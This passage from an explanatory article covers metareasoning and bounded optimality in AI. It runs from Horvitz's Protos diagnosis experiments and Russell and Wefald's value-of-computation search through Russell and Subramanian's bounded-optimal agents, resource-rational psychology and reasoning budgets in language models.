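In one ALARM case, Protos stopped after 9 seconds, having solved one of 108 subproblems, and recommended treating for hypovolemia. A complete analysis would have taken 865 seconds and led to the same treatment. Horvitz calculated a utility of 0.72 for the early decision and 0.66 for the late one. The scale comes from an imagined gamble in which a person accepts some risk of immediate, painless death in exchange for a chance to escape the emergency. A utility of 0.72 means the person would accept a risk of up to 28%, so a difference of 0.06 is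 large.

In another case, the observations were different and delay was more harmful for hypovolemia. Protos stopped after 89 seconds and 11 subproblems, and again recommended treating for hypovolemia. This was worth 0.21, compared with 0.18 for a complete analysis. But a computer that could finish the calculation instantly would have recommended treating for heart failure, for a value of 0.23. The EVC became positive again at about 120 seconds, too far ahead for Protos's lookahead to find.

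Horvitz also compared Protos with a simpler rule that stops when one of the bounds crosses the threshold. At that point, more computing can't change the decision unless the threshold moves. Of the nine cases in the dissertation, Protos stopped before the threshold in only three, and gained 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 over the simpler rule. In the other six, it stopped when a bound crossed the threshold, as the rule would. One of these six had the largest gain over a complete analysis, 0.51, and another had no gain because the probability was so close to the threshold that Protos had to solve almost the whole problem. Most of the benefit in these cases came from having bounds and knowing the threshold, and the EVC calculation added a little more.

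Horvitz warns that the cases are illustrations. He exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay because doctors usually have more time than in the models, and the available networks were too small for the method to be of much use under realistic conditions. The calculations also treat each network's exact probability as the truth, so they test how well Protos manages its time, not whether its medical knowledge is right. Nine chosen cases can't show how it would perform over a long series of patients, which Horvitz considered the more important measure but had no satisfactory way to calculate.

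### Valuing a single computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at the University of California, Berkeley, applied decision theory to smaller units of reasoning. They developed their method in the late 1980s and described it fully in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). In their theory, a computation is valuable because it might change which action the program takes.

Suppose a game program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.55. Looking further into B will either raise its rating to 0.65 or lower it to 0.45, with equal probability. If the rating rises, the program switches to B and gains 0.05. If it falls, the program plays A, as it would have done anyway. The computation is therefore worth 0.025, minus whatever the program loses by spending the time. The same computation on a third move rated at 0.30 would be worth nothing, because that move would still be rated well below A.

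To keep this calculation fast, Russell and Wefald made simplifying assumptions. The program considers computations one at a time, not in sequences, and values each as if the program had to act immediately afterward. In their game analysis, they also assumed that each computation changes the rating of only one move. The program can then use past searches to estimate how much a rating is likely to change, and carry out the computation with the highest net value. It stops when no computation has a positive net value.

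Russell and Wefald used these ideas in MGSS*, a search algorithm that they tested on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that can't affect the result. In their 1989 paper on game search, they reported that MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from choosing better which ones to examine.

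Under Horvitz's general theory, a program chooses among whole strategies and decides how long to run each one. This requires few control decisions, but the program needs information about how each strategy usually performs over time. Russell and Wefald's program builds its search one step at a time, so it can concentrate on the moves still in contention. However, it makes thousands of control decisions, and even a small overhead on each would add up. Protos falls between the two. It checks the value of continuing after every subproblem, but the weights determine the order in which it solves them.

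### When one step is not enough

The one-step assumption can make a program stop too soon. Suppose action A's rating is 0.10 higher than action B's, and each computation can change B's rating by at most 0.06. No single computation can change the decision, so each one appears worthless, but two together could put B ahead by 0.02. If each computation is equally likely to raise or lower B's rating by 0.06, the chance of two rises is one in four, so the pair is worth 0.005. A program that runs the second computation only if the first raises the rating will run 1.5 computations on average. A one-step program would never start this plan, even though it is worthwhile if running each computation lowers the value of the outcome by less than about 0.0033.

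How often this matters depends on the problem. Horvitz found that in most of his medical problems, once the EVC had fallen to zero it stayed there or recovered only briefly. He also cited a 1968 study by Gorry and Barnett of a program that chose tests for congenital heart disease. Considering longer sequences of tests did not make its diagnoses significantly more accurate. Russell and Wefald acknowledged in the Othello paper that the single-step assumption was untenable in general, even though their program played well with it.

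The problem is worse for programs that judge actions by running many random simulations. If one move has won 60 of 100 simulated games and another has won 50 of 100, one more game can't change which is ahead. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Nicholas Hay, Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Eyal Shimony treated the choice of simulations as a sequential decision problem, in which the value of a simulation includes the later simulations it might lead to. Solving that problem exactly usually takes too much computation, so they looked for approximations that account for more than one step. One estimates the value of a whole batch of simulations of the same action, which can show that 50 more games are worthwhile when one more is not.

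Hay and colleagues' methods did better than rules borrowed from bandit problems, both in single decisions and in Go. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings from every pull, so trying a bad machine loses money. A simulated loss takes only computing time, so it can be worth investigating a doubtful move if the result might change the program's decision.

Hay and colleagues also showed that a program using the one-step rule may stop too early but, if its estimates are correct, never continues when it should have stopped. If one more computation is worth its cost even when the program must act right afterward, stopping now can't be the best choice. Looking further ahead can correct the early stopping, but it doesn't guarantee a decision. In one of their examples, the best policy might go on computing forever with some sequences of results. On average,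 though, the number of computations can't exceed the value of a perfect answer divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing the exact answer would be worth 0.05 and each computation costs 0.001, the best policy will carry out at most 50 on average.

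## What is bounded optimality, and how did the work shape views of rational agents?

Bounded optimality means doing as well as possible with limited computing power. Horvitz and Russell both adopted the term but disagreed about what should be optimal. A program that uses its computing time well on one patient may still be a poor design for a hospital, because its stored rules or medical model may not suit most of the cases it handles.

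### Horvitz's two versions

In the July 1987 proceedings, bounded optimality is the last of three properties that Horvitz wanted in a reasoning system. For each problem, the system should choose the strategy or sequence of strategies with the highest comprehensive value from those it has.

The revised version of the paper has a broader definition. There, Horvitz describes bounded optimality as "the optimization of computational utility" under stated assumptions about which problems to expect and what resources will be available. The 1987 property becomes a special case called bounded strategic optimality:

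S* = the strategy S with the highest value of [max over r of u_c(S, r)]

Here r is the running time. This is the earlier rule for choosing a strategy, with acting immediately counted as one of the strategies.

The other version compares whole agents over many problems. An agent's score is a sum over the types of problem it will meet:

score = Σ (number of problems of type i) × (value of the agent's default action + net gain from its best strategy)

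Suppose a hospital can fill a computer's memory with stored emergency rules or with a large medical model. The rules give good default actions in urgent cases, while the model needs time to produce an answer. These are illustrative average values per patient:

| | Routine case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored rules | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent with a large model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In a clinic where 10 of every 100 patients are urgent, the agent with rules scores 60 and the agent with the model scores 76. In an emergency department where 60 of every 100 are urgent, the same agents score 60 and 56. The agent with the model is better only when fewer than half the patients are urgent.

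Horvitz suggested using such comparisons to judge what learning or a new capability would be worth. The formula assumes that the problems are independent of one another and of the agent, and that it doesn't matter when each one arises. A medical program would violate the independence assumption if its early mistakes caused patients to return sicker. A full comparison would also subtract the costs of hardware, maintenance and collecting the knowledge.

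The proceedings version of Horvitz's 1987 paper uses the term "bounded optimality" but defines it only for a single problem. The comparison of agents is in the revision, which cites work from as late as 1990. The broader definition, which covers doing well over a sequence of problems such as an agent's lifetime, probably dates from the book chapter that Horvitz published under the same title in 1989. His web page *Bounded optimality* credits the 1987 paper with introducing both the term and the broader goal.

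In the revision, Horvitz also adds a warning, absent from the proceedings version, that bounded optimality may not be well defined in every situation. One difficulty is that examining a program's beliefs can change them, which he compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Another is that a decision may depend on how many levels of metareasoning the program uses. If using one level favors stopping, using two favors continuing, and using three favors stopping again, it is unclear which choice is optimal.

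Even where an optimum exists, confirming it may be impractical. Checking during an emergency takes time, which makes the answer less valuable. A proof must also show that no other strategy, even an undiscovered one, could do better with the same resources. Horvitz therefore suggested checking designs in advance and comparing agents limited to a known set of strategies.

### The best program for a machine

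Russell and Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist at Cornell, made the idea mathematically precise in 1995. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start with a machine M and the set of all programs that can run on it. They then specify a set of environments E, with a probability for each, and a utility for everything that might happen there. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l, the bounded-optimal program is:

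l_opt = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

One of their examples is a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which. Perfect rationality, by contrast, requires the best possible move at every moment, even if no program could find it before the clock runs out. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that the aim was a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution, which bounded optimality has because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs.

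Bounded optimality also avoids the regress of control. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as requiring the best deliberation for each decision. Finding that deliberation takes time, and a program that uses a worse one fails the standard. Under bounded optimality, the program doesn't have to prove that its deliberation is the best, because the designer compares complete programs by their results, which already reflect the time spent on every level of metareasoning.

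Suppose a program without metareasoning scores 0.60, one with a simple stopping rule scores 0.67, and one that also checks the stopping rule scores 0.65. The program with the simple rule is the best of the three, and it doesn't need another level of control to confirm this. The designer has to find the best program, but can do so before the first patient arrives. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify how long the designer should search.

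Horvitz had already compared agents by judging each design over many problems, as Russell and Subramanian do. But he describes an agent by its default actions and strategies, while they allow any program the machine can run. The best program might contain no utilities and do no metareasoning.

They quote Horvitz's broad definition as an early use of the term and date it to 1987, although their reference list gives the later book chapter. They also cite his flexible algorithms alongside Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms, and thank him for discussions. However, they don't credit Horvitz alone with the idea, which they say seems to have become current in AI in the mid-1980s.

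### A provably optimal mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian proved optimality for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a set of decision procedures with known running times and average qualities, and runs some of them in a fixed order. When the deadline arrives, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed.

If the deadline is known, the optimal program is the single best procedure that will finish in time. If each second of delay has a fixed cost, the optimal program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that cost. If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can be better. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, a slow one takes 6 seconds and has a quality of 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds:

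| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.40 |
| Slow only | 0.36 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.48 |

Russell and Subramanian found algorithms that construct the best sequence for a given distribution of deadlines, and tested them on a simulated mail sorter. The machine had to read the postal code on each letter before the next letter arrived, or send the letter to a reject bin. It had 40 neural networks available, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best average arrival rate, one letter every 10 seconds, the optimal sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

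These agents are much simpler than Protos. They use the average quality of each network, so they can't stop early when a letter is easy to read. The proof shows that the sequence is the best program of this kind, but a more flexible program on the same machine might do better.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Finding the single best program is usually too difficult, and even a small change to the machine might change the answer. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets the worst-case version if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀:

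worst-case value of l on a machine k times as fast ≥ worst-case value of l′ on the original machine

A computer k times faster is enough to make up for the program's shortcomings. Complexity theorists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, so their results hold across different computers. The constant k could be 3 or a million, but Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such a program for a realistic task unless k were enormous.

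They also showed that one program can meet this standard under many kinds of time pressure. It follows the doubling schedule described earlier, and in each run it uses the best program for a deadline of that length. If those programs are exactly optimal, it can match the best program for each kind of deadline when run on a machine four times as fast.

This universal program still needs a stopping rule. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If an answer instead loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the designer must specify the quality at which the program should accept its answer. Russell and Subramanian call this an "aspiration level", Simon's term for the standard that a satisficer uses. This level depends on the optimal program's performance, which the designer must therefore know first.

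### What remains difficult

Bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but usually gives no practical way to find it. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, supports it as the goal of agent design but identifies two open questions: which problems a designer should expect the agent to face, and how to find the best agent, which is typically intractable even when the designer knows those problems.

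The optimal agent can depend on which problems the designer expects. In the hospital example, a designer who expects 10% of cases to be urgent will choose the large model, which is the worse choice if 60% are actually urgent.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, find that specifying and computing a bounded-optimal agent can be hard even in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent tries to reach holes that appear and disappear. Learning makes the problem harder. Russell and Subramanian note that if an agent's program is too small to deal with everything it will face, there may be no stable best design, and the agent may have to keep rewriting itself.

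### Using idle time

Judging an agent over a series of problems, rather than only the current one, also makes its idle time valuable. When no patient needs attention, a program that expects more patients can solve likely problems in advance. The revised version of the 1987 paper suggests using idle time to build a library of answers, giving priority to problems that are likely, important or urgent.

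Horvitz developed this into a theory of continual computation in papers from 1997 onward, including *Principles and Applications of Continual Computation* (2001). A 1998 paper applied the theory to fetching content over a slow network before the user asks for it.

Suppose each second of work done in advance saves one second later. The next problem will be A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.3, and A takes 10 seconds to solve while B takes 30. Each idle second spent on A then saves 0.5 seconds on average, and each one spent on B saves 0.3. With 15 idle seconds, the program should finish A and spend the other 5 on B, for an expected saving of 6.5 seconds. If delay is three times as harmful for B, each second spent on B is worth 0.9, compared with 0.5 for A, so the program should start with B.

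### Computational rationality

Horvitz later applied the theory to human thought. In *Computational rationality* (2015), Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum argue that AI, psychology and neuroscience are converging on a shared view of intelligence. On this view, an intelligent agent tries to maximize expected utility but usually has to approximate, and it takes into account the time and other resources that computing uses. The approximations can be built in by engineers or evolution, or the agent can choose them itself through metareasoning. The article draws explicitly on Horvitz's earlier research, citing the 1987 paper and the work on continual computation, and includes a graph of a medical program using bounded conditioning until the EVC falls to zero.

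Gershman and colleagues use this view to explain some apparent failures of human reasoning. One example is the sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." Readers tend to assume that the woman brought the sandwich, so they get stuck at "tripped". The sentence is grammatical when it means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. A program that keeps only a few possible interpretations can make the same mistake, because it may discard the correct one before it reaches the last word.

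Considering only a few possibilities can nevertheless be a good policy. Suppose a person makes many small choices between two options, each time with a 70% chance that a particular option is right. The person can't read off this probability directly, but can imagine outcomes that occur with the right frequencies, and goes with the majority. If acting takes as long as imagining ten outcomes, the results are:

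| Outcomes imagined | Chance of a correct choice | Correct choices per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 4.7 |

Imagining a single outcome is best here, even though it leads to more mistakes than imagining three. Imagining more outcomes would be worthwhile if the stakes were larger or the actions slower.

### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have turned this approach into a research method called resource-rational analysis. A researcher specifies the problem people face, the mental operations available to them, and the resources those operations use. The researcher then works out the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. The definition of a resource-rational strategy closely resembles Russell and Subramanian's, but replaces the machine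 with a brain and programs with mental strategies.

One objection is that people would need to know how much time and effort their thinking takes, and working that out might be as hard as solving the original problem. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on the brain having some mechanism that responds to these demands. They reply that evolution could have supplied fixed rules, though such rules would work well only in situations evolution had prepared people for.

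They also cite evidence that people adjust as they go to the time and effort that thinking takes. In one type of experiment, participants choose between tasks that differ in mental effort and possible reward, and they consistently trade one against the other. In another study, people sorting lists chose strategies that sensibly balanced time and accuracy for the type of list. Such evidence is strongest when researchers decide how heavily time and effort count before they look at the choices, since almost any behavior is rational under some assumption about that weighting.

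Writers disagree about whether people ought to meet this standard or the classical one. An essay on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, recommends judging people by bounded optimality, because deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some philosophers regard human limits as irrelevant to what rationality requires, while the principle that "ought implies can" suggests that nobody is obliged to do a calculation they can't do.

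### Reasoning time in language models

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes time and money. By early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let developers control how much of this reasoning a model does. This resembles flexible computation, but developers can set a limit in advance without estimating what further reasoning is worth. The resemblance alone is not evidence that the companies took the idea from Horvitz.

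*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and colleagues, including Griffiths, has a clearer link to the metareasoning tradition. They trained models with a reward, based on the value of computation, that penalized unnecessary reasoning. The three models they tested generated 20% to 37% less text than with standard methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

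Horvitz returned to diagnosis in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper with Harsha Nori and colleagues. They turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model asks questions and orders tests, and tracked the cost of the tests. Their system, which has a language model play a panel of doctors, reached the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and spent 70% less on tests than the same model without the panel. Physicians averaged 20%, but they had to work without reference materials or colleagues. The study continues Horvitz's interest in weighing better decisions against the resources needed to reach them, but it measures spending on medical tests, not the model's reasoning time.
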